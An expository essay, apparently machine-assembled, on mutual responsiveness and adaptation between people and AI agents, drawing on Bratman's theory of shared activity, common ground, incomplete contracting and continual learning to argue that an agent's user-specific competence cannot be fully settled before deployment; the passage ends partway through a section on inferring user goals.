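# Mutual responsiveness and adaptation between people and AI agents

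## What it means for a person and an agent to respond to each other

Mutual responsiveness between a person and an AI agent means that each adjusts to what the other does and intends while they work on a task together. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of it. Someone might ask an agent to reorganise a spreadsheet, correct one of its first changes, and then rethink the whole request after seeing the result. If the agent works well, it also adjusts what it does in response. Researchers study these adjustments under several names, including human-AI teaming, mixed-initiative interaction and co-adaptation. The core idea comes from philosophers who asked what it takes for two people to act together.

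### Two flatmates and a living room

*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared cooperative activity to machines, but first explains it with two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room. John finishes dusting before Bob starts to vacuum, they arrange the work so that they don't both need the sink at once, and Bob offers to lift the sofa when John wants to get underneath it. Bratman's own examples are singing a duet and painting a house. His essay *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1999, first published in 1992) gives such activities three features: commitment to the joint activity, mutual responsiveness, and commitment to mutual support.

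John and Bob are committed to the joint activity because each intends that they clean the room together, and that intention keeps them at it until the room is clean. Their reasons can differ: John may want a tidy home, while Bob hopes to find a lost AirPod. Mutual support means that John is prepared to help if Bob struggles with the windows. He can still decline if the windows would take him another hour, but he has to consider the request. In *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, the roboticist Guy Hoffman (2003) points out that Bratman requires only a willingness to help in at least some relevant circumstances.

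An example of mutual responsiveness is Bob starting to fill the mop bucket when he sees that John has nearly finished vacuuming. In a duet, Bratman writes, each singer tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, and knows that the other is trying to do the same. Singing along to a recording lacks this mutual effort, because only the singer can adjust.

To be partners, two people need a shared goal as well as responsiveness to each other. Strangers on a crowded pavement read each other's movements and step aside in time, often with great skill, but they are not walking together because their adjustments serve no shared goal. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) takes this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Cooperation between an agent and a user likewise depends on whether the agent's reactions keep the joint task on course, so reacting quickly to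 everything the user types is weak evidence of it.

### Plans that fit together

A subplan is one partner's plan for their part of the joint task. Bratman requires that the partners' subplans mesh, meaning that the partners can carry out all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example in which subplans don't mesh, where two people intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple. John and Bob's subplans wouldn't mesh either if John insisted on an expensive ecological cleaner from the supermarket and Bob insisted on the cheap one under the sink.

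The plans do not have to be identical or completely settled in advance, but each partner has to intend that they mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that partners whose plans happened to agree, but who would do nothing if the plans stopped agreeing, would lack the cooperative attitude that the theory describes. Hoffman draws from this the practical lesson for machines that partners maintain the mesh by adjusting their subplans as circumstances change, as well as checking it at the start.

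The condition also excludes some kinds of coercion and deception. Suppose John's subplan is to clean without chemicals, and Bob tells him the bucket contains only ecological cleaner when Bob has added chemicals to it. Bob's subplan makes John's impossible, so the two do not mesh, even though John believes they do. Coercion is excluded for a related reason. If one person takes a companion to Boston locked in the boot of a car, the companion's own intention to travel plays no part in the trip. In the 2022 lecture, Bratman handles this case with a separate condition, that each must intend the trip to come about partly through the other's intention.

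Neither condition covers every case. A lie about something on which John has no plan would leave the subplans compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adding a constraint on motives, because an activity may not count as shared if someone joins it mainly to control the other participant. Bratman lists coerced and deceived participation among the hard cases for anyone who thinks that sharing an intention always creates obligations. That would make little sense if coercion and deception always prevented people from sharing an intention.

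### Agreeing in advance and adjusting on the way

Bratman distinguishes responsiveness of intention, in which each partner makes a subplan that takes account of the other's, from responsiveness in action, in which each partner watches how the other is doing during the work and adjusts. John and Bob could manage with the first kind alone. They could agree that John will vacuum before he leaves for work and Bob will mop in the evening, and then each do his part without seeing the other. Bratman, as cited by Cila, calls this "prepackaged cooperation". It is not a shared cooperative activity, which also needs responsiveness in action. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's theory by the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, states the full requirement that the shared intention must lead to the joint activity through public mutual responsiveness, in both subplans and actions, that tracks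 the end the partners intend.

The best reason to insist on the second part comes from Bratman's general theory of planning, which holds that people's plans are normally partial. Someone who decides to visit a sister in Boston next month buys the air ticket now and leaves the route from the airport for later, partly because nobody can work out every detail in advance and partly because better information will turn up. Two partners with partial plans will each fill in gaps as they go, and a choice that one makes can spoil the other's. An agreement they made at breakfast covers only the choices they had thought of by then.

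Much work with AI agents is close to prepackaged. A user writes a detailed brief, the agent works alone for an hour, and the user reads the result. This is fine when the brief covers the job. But when the agent finds that half the data is missing, or the user works out what they want only after seeing a draft, someone has to adjust partway through without guidance from the brief.

### From flatmates to machines

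Cila uses Bratman's three features to set out what designers must provide. Commitment to the joint activity covers who does what and whether users can see the agent's intentions and rules of conduct. Mutual support covers offering and requesting help. Responsiveness covers three qualities: autonomy and control, intelligibility, and common ground.

An imagined product shows all three. A war veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder wears a jacket that tracks his heart rate and muscle tension. When they rise, the jacket guides him through deep abdominal breathing. When the stress grows too strong for him to control, the jacket holds him still.

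Autonomy and control concern which decisions the jacket makes. Cila divides an agent's work into sensing, planning and acting, and the jacket has high autonomy in all three: it detects the stress, picks a response and carries it out. By contrast, Packbot, a military robot that searches for bombs, is poor at spotting obstacles, so a person has to step in before it damages itself, and the robot then moves clear on its own. The veteran keeps control of the jacket because he can override it or switch it on early, for instance before he walks into a crowd. A garment that immobilises its wearer against his will would plainly be coercive, and the veteran's consent and power to cancel keep the two subplans in mesh. The example leaves open whether a man in a panic can use an override sensibly.

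The division of control between a person and an agent can change over time. Tariff Agent, a program that predicts the cheapest electricity tariff for the next day, lets households switch at any time between suggestions only, partial automation and full automation. Cila connects this to Bratman's idea that partners should adjust their contributions to how the other is doing.

Intelligibility means that the veteran understands what the jacket senses and how it behaves, and so knows what to expect from it. People easily misjudge what a system can do. Users of Tariff Agent thought its predictions were smarter and more complex than they were, even though the home page explained the method. Owners of the Nest, a thermostat that learns a household's habits, wasted energy because they overestimated its ability to learn. Cila notes that underestimating a system is also harmful, because people then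 ignore it or supervise it too closely.

Common ground is an older idea from the study of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts with two pianists, Alan and Barbara, playing a duet. They must coordinate content by playing the same piece, and process by matching each other's entrances, tempo and loudness. They need a great deal of shared information even to begin, and their common ground is this mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. The term applies to the pair rather than to either person alone, and it requires more than matching beliefs. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but they have no common ground if neither has any idea what the other believes.

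For the veteran and the jacket to have common ground, the jacket has to distinguish stress from other causes of a racing heart, such as running for a bus, and he has to be able to tell what state the jacket is in and what it is about to do. People in the same room start with some common ground because they mostly see and hear the same things, whereas the jacket has only a pulse reading and can't detect that he is running for a bus.

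The jacket differs from the flatmates in two ways. First, Bratman deliberately limits the theory to pairs with no structure of authority between them, and sets aside cases like an orchestra under its conductor. A user and an agent are rarely such a pair, since the user gives the instructions and can end the work at any time. Second, the jacket doesn't meet the clause about knowing. The veteran may well know that the jacket is adjusting to him, but nothing in the jacket's design represents the fact that he is also adjusting to it.

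### Obedience, personalization and adaptation

Suppose a user is preparing a monthly sales report with an agent and tells it to delete the regional table, forgetting that the summary on page one refers to it. An obedient agent deletes the table, which requires nothing from the user beyond the instruction. A responsive agent considers the user's wider plan, and either asks first or deletes the table and points out the broken reference. Responsiveness also requires the user to read that message and decide what to do about it.

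Personalization is one-way adaptation, in which the agent fits its behaviour to a particular user. For example, after a few months the agent might write its reports in euros and leave out pie charts because the user dislikes them, while the user may not have changed how they work.

Adaptation is a lasting change in how one partner behaves, caused by experience with the other. If John and Bob respond to each other all afternoon but clean exactly as before the next week, they have been responsive without adapting. Adaptation can also happen without much responsiveness. The Nest thermostat adapts to its household, but a study that Cila reports found that owners saw the changes it initiated only after it had made them. This leaves them little chance to respond before the temperature changes.

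*Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) presents a scheme for describing joint systems, based on a literature review and interviews with nine researchers. The scheme records whether the human, the AI or both can adapt, and calls a system co-adaptive when both can learn. Holter and El-Assady left out "neither" because they assume that a person who works on a task with a system always learns something. Either partner may get better at the task or at communicating, for instance by learning the other's goals and preferences. In one system they describe, six AI agents help an analyst sort documents into topics. At first the agents only collect data while the analyst leads. Once they have learned the analyst's preferences, they begin to make changes themselves, and they treat a suggestion that the analyst keeps ignoring as feedback. Some of the interviewed researchers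 found the scheme's categories too primitive for human learning, which Holter and El-Assady accept as a limitation.

The scheme also has no axis for time, but how a change comes about depends heavily on the span of time it covers. A turn is one message and the reply to it. A session is one continuous stretch of work, usually on a single task. In the sales-report example, the changes might be as follows.

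| Span | The agent | The user |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | Redraws a chart after a correction | Rewords a request that the agent misread |
| One session | Keeps to euros for the rest of the report after a single reminder | Starts to hand over whole sections instead of single paragraphs |
| Many sessions | Begins next month's report from last month's layout | Knows which figures to check by hand |

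The first row shows responsiveness without adaptation, the last row shows full adaptation, and the middle row falls between the two.

### How a language-model agent can change

People usually remember at least some of what they learned the day before, but language models don't work that way because of the difference between their weights and their context.

The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns the text it reads into the text it writes. Training sets them through a very large number of small corrections, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the text the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of any files it has opened, and any stored notes. Changing the context changes how the model behaves, even when the weights stay the same.

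An agent can respond to a user within a session because the user's earlier messages stay in its context. If the user writes that all amounts should be in euros, that sentence influences every later answer. When the session ends, that context is no longer used. The same model starts the next session without any trace of the remark, unless the software around it has saved a note ("amounts in euros") and inserts it into the new context. Much of what looks like an agent's memory of a user consists of such notes.

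The other way is to change the weights by training the model further on records of past work. A preference learned this way no longer needs a note, but it affects everyone who uses those weights unless the developer keeps a separate version for each user. It is also hard to inspect, because nobody can find the euro preference by reading through billions of numbers, whereas a user can read a note and delete it if it is wrong.

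Older descriptions of adaptive systems tend to omit the first route. Holter and El-Assady repeat a common distinction between agents that developers train once and those they keep updating, perhaps by adjusting parameters (weights) or by retraining. A language-model agent that was trained only once can still treat a user differently after a year of notes. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that a model whose behaviour is fixed once training ends is no longer sufficient for new tasks in new settings. They point to test-time training, which continues to train a model while it is in use and so makes the distinction between using a model and changing it less clear.

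### Whether an AI can be a partner

All of this assumes that something a machine does can count as responding to a partner, which several philosophers deny. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), build their case on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, which is knowing what one is doing, and why, without having to observe oneself. In joint work, no one person needs all of this knowledge. A sailor who hauls a rope in a storm may not know the captain's route, but can explain why they are hauling it by what the crew is doing, and relies on the captain for the rest, as an actor relies on a playwright.

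Suppose the playwright now replaces the actor with an AI tool that recites the lines with pauses and inflection. The performance may be good, but Zhang and Varshney argue that the tool has no grasp of a joint aim and does not rely on anyone else's knowledge of one. They take from the philosopher Sebastian Rödl the claim that joint action needs "consciousness of consciousness", meaning that each partner is aware of the shared undertaking and aware that the other is aware of it. A machine without consciousness cannot have this awareness. In their view, better imitation would not help and would only leave the playwright more alone.

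If Rödl is right about what joint action requires, the conclusion follows for any system that lacks consciousness. But Bratman's theory has no such requirement. It explains joint action in terms of intentions, plans that mesh, and facts that are out in the open between the partners. Bratman also allows that much of what partners intend about each other may be implicit, consisting only of dispositions to notice and respond. The example also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a tool that reads out a script has no occasion to respond to anything. Zhang and Varshney go on to describe AI-assisted work in general as static, which does not fit an agent that drops its plan when the user objects.

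The reply to their objection is a functional reading of Bratman, on which what matters about an intention is what it does. An intention to go to Boston leads a person to look for means, such as a ticket. It rules out conflicting options, such as a flight to Paris the same day, and it stays in place until new information gives a reason to reconsider. An agent could do a good part of this by keeping a written plan, searching for missing steps, rejecting actions that would interfere with the user's part, and revising the plan when the user changes direction. Bratman leaves a little room for this reading by remarking that different psychological mechanisms could do what the theory describes, but the remark is about human minds, and Bratman does not extend it to software.

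Grosz and Kraus (1996) wrote of teams of people and computers working towards a shared goal, and treated the intentions of several agents as part of any collaborative plan. More recently, Chai and Railton describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing these things without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a little agency, and an agent built on a language model has more. They also describe attempts to let AI systems model a partner by inferring beliefs and preferences from the partner's choices. The same choices always fit more than one set of beliefs and preferences, but this is also true when people try to understand each other. Researchers disagree about how well current models do this. Some studies find that large models have developed an ability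 to attribute beliefs to others, while others explain the results by superficial patterns in the tests.

Chai and Railton add a comparison with corporations, which pursue goals, cooperate, and follow or break rules without having a unified mind. The comparison shows that people can deal with such an agent under common rules. It shows less about mutual recognition, because a corporation, unlike a language model, is made up of people, and a customer who wants to be understood can usually reach one of them.

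An example from the philosopher John Searle further challenges the functional reading. Picnickers in a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle concludes that the difference between the two groups must be internal, since their outward behaviour is identical. A functionalist can answer that the behaviour is identical only as long as nothing goes wrong. If someone trips, the dancers rearrange themselves around the gap, while the picnickers have no formation to repair. A similar test works on agents. An evaluator can change the user's plan halfway, or block one of the agent's own steps, and see whether the agent's other actions shift in a way that serves the joint task.

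The functional reading gives up the claim that the agent recognises the user as a fellow subject. Chai and Railton concede that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and feeling, and that their apparent supportiveness is shallow simulation. For the agent, "knowing that the other is trying to respond" means only having a usable model of the user's adjustments. The reading also covers only part of why people care about acting together. Bratman observes that they often value it for its own sake, as with a string quartet, and an account of what an agent does for the task does not explain this. The reading leaves out obligation too, at least on Gilbert's view of shared activity, where a partner may not walk away without the other's agreement. A user who closes the window halfway through a report has not broken such an obligation to the agent.

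Researchers can investigate whether a person and an agent adjust to each other and whether their work benefits, but such adjustment does not justify users in attributing a mind to the agent. Cila, who wants agents to signal their intentions clearly, calls this attribution "purely illusory" and adds that the right tricks can make the impression last. Joggobot, a small drone that accompanies runners, twitches in mid-air to get them to speed up. A runner can respond to the twitch without supposing that the drone wants anything.

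## Why an agent's competence cannot be settled before deployment

Developers usually test an agent before releasing it by giving it tasks and grading the results. The score measures how well the agent meets the standards of whoever wrote the grading criteria. But if working well with someone means responding to what that person does and intends, part of the agent's performance depends on a user the developer has never met. This is the basis of an argument that nobody can settle an agent's competence before deployment, when it starts working for real users.

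1. Users cannot state all their criteria for good work in advance.
2. The criteria of different users conflict.
3. Users form some of their goals during the work.
4. Users and their circumstances change.
5. So being good at helping a particular user is partly a relation between the agent and that user, and only use can establish it.

"Competence" here means helping a particular user well. Much of that is the same for everyone, such as writing code that runs or adding up a column correctly, and ordinary tests can measure it. The argument that competence cannot be settled before deployment is about the part that differs from user to user.

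### Criteria that users leave out

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what they get for it, in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people rarely write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't think of every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't check some of the things that matter. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

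Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the numerical score that an AI system learns to maximise. They call the resulting gaps "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, which can produce far too many outputs for anyone to rate them all beforehand.

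More effort does not necessarily close the gaps. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, next to it, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. The task grew longer as Garfinkel demanded more precision, because each explanation contained new things that needed explaining, and the students eventually gave up.

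But an agent can often fill a gap without help from the user. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and then a vase is placed in its path. If its reward function covers only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because people know that movers shouldn't break things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need access to shared norms of this kind. A language model has an advantage over the robot because it has learned many of these norms from its training text. Norms don't decide every case, though. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, speed may matter more than the vase, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. The first premise therefore supports the conclusion only for criteria that neither the user nor common sense supplies.

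Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, provide some evidence on how many such criteria there are. They had 30 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent, either writing abstracts for scientific papers or making charts. As each person edited and commented, a language model turned their reactions into a rubric, a growing list of pass-or-fail criteria. When a language model wrote the criteria from the instructions alone, the agent's first drafts passed 98.3% of them for abstracts and 88.7% for charts. On the rubrics that grew during the work, the first drafts passed only 82.3% and 66.4%.

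People who wrote their criteria in advance did better than the language model, which weakens the apparent support for the first premise. For abstracts, rubrics that doctoral students wrote beforehand caught about as many failures as rubrics that grew during the work. For charts, the growing rubrics caught 17.9% more than those written beforehand. Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the chart rubrics had less training and motivation. If so, users could learn to state some of the criteria they seem unable to state. A rubric built from complaints about a draft will also tend to find fault with that draft.

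### Criteria that conflict

One expert in the study liked to enumerate points, and another avoided it. Some of the people making charts cared most about how the underlying web page was coded, while others wanted error bars and significance tests.

Only the disagreement about enumeration is a true conflict, because an agent can't both enumerate and not enumerate. It can give everyone both tidy code and error bars. Many personal criteria are just things that other users didn't think of, and a developer could meet them all at once, although adding too many features would clutter the charts.

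Even a true conflict is easy to resolve if the user can name it. The developer can add a setting, or the user can write "no numbered lists" in the instructions. The difficult cases are preferences that both differ between users and go unmentioned, perhaps because users only notice them when the agent violates them.

### Goals that form during the work

Suchman compares two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, waves, clouds and the sound of water against the boat. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman argues that all purposeful action is more like Trukese navigation, even when people have plans. A plan works like a map, which can omit most of the terrain because travellers can look around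 them.

The example of the navigators supports only a modest version of the third premise, because both navigators know where they are going. Even if the route is undecided, a tester can define success in advance as reaching the island. Suchman, drawing on Garfinkel, also makes the stronger claim that people often don't know in any detail what outcome they want until they encounter one they like, which they then describe as what they wanted all along. In that case, a tester can't define success in advance, because the user doesn't yet know what would count as success.

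Suchman's own case study was of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system that was supposed to act as an expert on the machine. Its designers assumed that people's actions follow from plans, so a machine can communicate with its users by recognising their plans. Suchman concluded that the system's insensitivity to particular circumstances made the design possible and also set its basic limit. A current agent has much better access to the circumstances than the photocopier, because it can read a user's files and ask the user what they mean, but it still can't find out a goal that the user hasn't formed.

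More recent sources also make the stronger claim. For *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025) interviewed engineers at an industrial laboratory and spent two years developing an assistant for factory work. They list indeterminacy as a basic feature of human interaction, meaning that participants often settle on the goal through the interaction itself. They base this point on earlier social science, including Suchman and Garfinkel, so they add little independent evidence for it.

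Wang and Lu (2025), two Microsoft researchers, make a similar point about professional work in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, a conceptual framework with no experiment. People often discover what the problem is by working on it. In a later version of the paper, they name three ways work changes along the way. With the monthly sales report, the user may decide that it should explain a fall in sales instead of listing figures (reframing), move the regional analysis to the front (reorganization), or drop the charts for an hour to investigate one suspicious number (reorientation). A rubric written at the start could still apply after reorganization or reorientation, but probably not after reframing.

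This does not apply to every task. Someone who wants fifty files converted to PDF knows exactly what they want, so the developer can test the file converter thoroughly before release. One way to separate such tasks from others is to ask whether the human and the machine share a goal, and whether people have fully described and anticipated the goals and tasks. If the two have separate goals but take account of each other, they are coordinating. If they share a goal and people have anticipated everything the machine might do, they are collaborating, in a narrow sense. If they share a goal but people haven't anticipated everything, they are cooperating. A fourth category, social partnership, depends on what sort of beings the partners are. An agent that helps decide what the sales report should argue falls under cooperation, and even that category assumes that the human has defined the goal.

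An agent that searches, reads and replans also has no fixed path when it starts. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, describe agents as having "open-ended agency", because nobody can fully specify beforehand what they will do or fully verify it afterwards. The first difficulty is a reason an agent's competence can't be settled before deployment, but the second means that using the agent won't settle it either. For example, a user can be pleased for months with reports that contain an error nobody has noticed.

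### Users and circumstances that change

The fourth premise is defended most fully in research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) criticises the usual practice of training a system, fixing its behaviour, and retraining it when it gets worse. It gives four reasons why a fixed system falls behind: the system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender changes what people like; the surroundings also change by themselves; goals shift; and situations come up that never occurred in training. Even a robot arm that repeats one movement drifts as its joints wear.

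One example is Cursor Tab, a program that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. After this retraining, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. These figures don't separate the effect of continual updating from that of a single good round of training on the same feedback. The example also concerns users in general, so it shows that deployment supplies useful information, but not that each user needs something different.

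Change by itself is a reason to test again, and Behdin and colleagues concede that regular retraining is also a form of adaptation. If a user's preferences shift once a year, a yearly check may be enough. The same goes for changes in the agent. Lou and colleagues point out that model updates, new tools and stored memories can make the "same" agent behave differently from one session to the next. A developer can test an updated version before release, but memories build up during use.

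The conclusion contains two separate claims, that competence is partly a relation and that only use can establish it. Whether a shoe fits is a relation between the shoe and a foot, but a shop can settle it before the sale by measuring the foot. The equivalent for an agent would be to find out beforehand what its users want, which fails to the extent that they can't describe it, haven't decided yet, or will want something else later. A trial with the actual user before release would help, but it would already be a form of use.

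### Two users and ten reports

A simple example shows how much an agent's performance can depend on meeting the user. Suppose an agent writes ten monthly reports for each user. Half the users want the summary as a table and half want it as prose. For now, only the format matters, so a report scores 1 if the summary is in the format the user wants and 0 if it isn't.

An agent that always writes a table scores 1 with half the users and 0 with the rest, so it averages 0.5. Always writing prose gives the same average, and so does choosing by coin toss each month. Another agent starts with a table and, if the user rejects it, writes prose from then on. It gets all ten reports right for users who want tables and nine out of ten for users who want prose, so it averages 0.95, which is 0.45 more than the others.

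Real users agree on many criteria. Suppose 70% of the criteria are common to both types, close to the share Wang and colleagues measured, and both agents meet these criteria. The fixed agent then scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the learning agent scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985. The gain shrinks to 0.135. In general, if a share *s* of the criteria is common and there are *n* reports, the gain is (1 − *s*)(*n* − 1)/(2*n*). It is zero for a single report, since the agent has had no chance to learn, and approaches (1 − *s*)/2 as *n* grows.

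The gain also shrinks if most users want the same thing. The table includes the case in which 80% want tables.

| Users | Share of criteria in common | Fixed agent | Learning agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half want tables, half prose | 0% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Half want tables, half prose | 70% | 0.85 | 0.985 | 0.135 |
| 80% want tables, 20% prose | 0% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 80% want tables, 20% prose | 70% | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.054 |

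These averages can make learning about the user seem worth only a few points, partly because they hide how the fixed agent's failures are distributed. In the second row, its score of 0.85 is the average of a perfect 1.0 for half the users and 0.7 for the other half, who get the wrong format every month for ten months. The average also treats a report that meets 70% of the criteria as 70% as good. If the user can only send out a report that meets all of them, meeting the common criteria earns no partial credit, and the gain from learning returns to 0.45.

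The example favors the learning agent, because one rejection reveals everything it needs to know. It also understates what both agents could do, since either could ask the user which format they want. Asking would work here because there is only one preference and the user knows it.

### A fixed rule for learning

The strongest objection to the argument is that the learning agent in this example also follows a fixed rule. A developer can write, test and freeze the rule "Start with a table and switch to prose if the user rejects it" before release. A policy is any rule for choosing an agent's next action based on what it has observed so far, so a policy can include instructions for learning.

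The objection has mathematical support. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed. Under this definition, an agent is the same thing as a policy, and the function never changes, however much the agent learns.

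Abel and colleagues describe learning by adding a set of simpler policies, which they call a basis, and a learning rule *σ* that picks one of them, *σ*(*h*), after each history *h*. The agent then does whatever that policy would do after *h*. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly separates a policy from the rule that chooses it.

In the example, the basis contains "always write a table" and "always write prose". The agent starts with tables, changes policy at most once, and then stops learning. But if users sometimes change their minds, perhaps because a new manager prefers tables, a better agent would switch formats after every rejection and might never settle. Abel and colleagues call a problem continual if all the best agents keep searching in this way.

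But whether an agent is still learning depends on the choice of basis. If "switch after every rejection" counts as one of the simple policies, the same agent settled on it from the start and never learned. Abel and colleagues prove that, for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases make the agent appear to switch between simpler policies. So an agent's ability to adapt doesn't prevent a developer from fixing its rules in advance.

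Agents built on language models often adapt through their context while their weights stay fixed. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can in principle count as a learning rule, but they leave open whether a context of limited length can hold enough for an agent to keep learning over a long deployment.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. A developer can fix the learning rule before release, but not the behaviour it will produce with a particular user, because that depends on reactions that haven't happened yet. In the example, the learning agent never scores below 0.9 with either type of user. That settles its competence with those two types before deployment, but real users may not resemble them.

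If a third type of user wants only a chart, the rule will switch from a table to prose and score 0. If a user who likes tables rejects the first report because of a wrong figure, the agent will mistake this for a complaint about format and use prose from then on. Only one of its ten reports will be in the right format, whereas the fixed agent would have got all ten right.

Tests before release must therefore examine the rule. A benchmark of separate tasks can't do that, because the fixed agent and the learning agent both write a table for the first report and get identical scores. To tell them apart, a test needs a series of tasks with feedback in between. It also needs users who differ, change their minds, and make complaints the agent might misinterpret. Behdin and colleagues recommend disturbing a system during development, for example by altering its rewards or distorting what it observes,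 to see how it copes.

They also want checks to continue after release, with a fallback policy ready if the system misbehaves. The ride-hailing company Lyft, for instance, alternated between policies in live use to compare their effects before introducing a matching system that keeps learning.

Some developers will conclude that it is safer not to let an agent learn, since they can test fixed behaviour more thoroughly. They are right that learning makes testing harder, because the agent's behaviour can then depend on how users have reacted to it. Even if users could only accept or reject each report, ten reports would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of reactions, and users who reply in sentences can react in many more ways. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed systems also become unsafe as the world changes. That is a good reason not to assume that a fixed agent is safe, but it doesn't show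 that a learning agent is safer.

### What better models leave to learn

Another objection is that although users vary, their differences will matter less as models become more capable. On this view, more capable models have more information about what people want, so they should need to learn less about each person.

Suppose the users in the example are evenly split again, but a better model can tell from the wording of a request which format the user wants, and is right 80% of the time. It scores 0.8 without learning from earlier reports, and 0.98 if it also learns from the first result. Better guessing therefore reduces the gain from learning from 0.45 to 0.18, as the third row of the table shows. But if two users send exactly the same request and want opposite formats, no model, however capable, can satisfy both at the first attempt, because the request does not contain the information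 needed to tell them apart.

A more general reply is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed presented at a University of Alberta seminar in 2023. As the research institute Amii (2023) summarises it, the world is often orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy and does better if it keeps adapting. This seems to leave room for the objection, since a bigger model might eventually catch up. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, which makes the environment always bigger than the agent. In this setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, whatever its capacity.

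This result is less decisive than it sounds, because Lewandowski and colleagues score agents on "interactivity", a measure of how well they keep adapting their behaviour. Agents that stop adapting score worse, as expected. The result also does not show how much is left to learn about one person's sales reports. Some problems eventually leave nothing more to learn. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has solved the game and would not improve with further learning.

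Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Their agent improved less at writing abstracts than at making charts, and they suggest that the underlying model was already good at writing and so had less room to improve. This fits the objection, but they also measured shared and personal criteria separately. In writing, adaptation raised the agent's success rate by only 0.3–1.9% on shared criteria, depending on the method, but by 6.2–9.4% on personal ones. For charts, the gains were 6.1–8.8% on shared criteria and 13.8–19.6% on personal ones. Where the model was already strong, the agent had little left to learn about what everyone wants but could still learn about the individual.

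The objection is about what happens as models improve, but this study used a single, fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B, with five people for each combination of task and method. Abstracts and charts also differ in many ways besides how well the model handles them. A proper test would involve adapting several models of different ability to the same users and measuring whether the gain on personal criteria shrinks as the models get better.

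## Finding out what the user wants during a task

However capable the model is, a request leaves out some of what the user wants, so the agent has to find out the rest during the task. Suppose the user with the monthly sales report writes, "Make this shorter for Thursday's meeting." The agent has to guess what "shorter" means, decide whether to act on the guess or ask, show the user what it assumed, and fix the report if the assumption was wrong.

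*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks in spring 2026 on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. Most users gave vague, high-level goals, and 41% asked for everything at once instead of breaking the work into steps. Users wrote more precisely when more was at stake, but only by about a fifth on the researchers' scale.

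### Guessing the goal

A guess is more useful if the agent also estimates how likely it is to be right. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It kept learning by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar.

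LookOut only had to choose between two possibilities. An agent working on a report faces many more, and its evidence is mostly what the user has written. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can infer what a person thinks and intends from such evidence. In the study, 25 pairs of people did the Map Task, in which a Guide describes a route in text messages and a Follower draws it on another map. The participants labeled each of their 2,987 actions to record how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner understood them, and why they had acted. The models then had to predict these labels from the session history.

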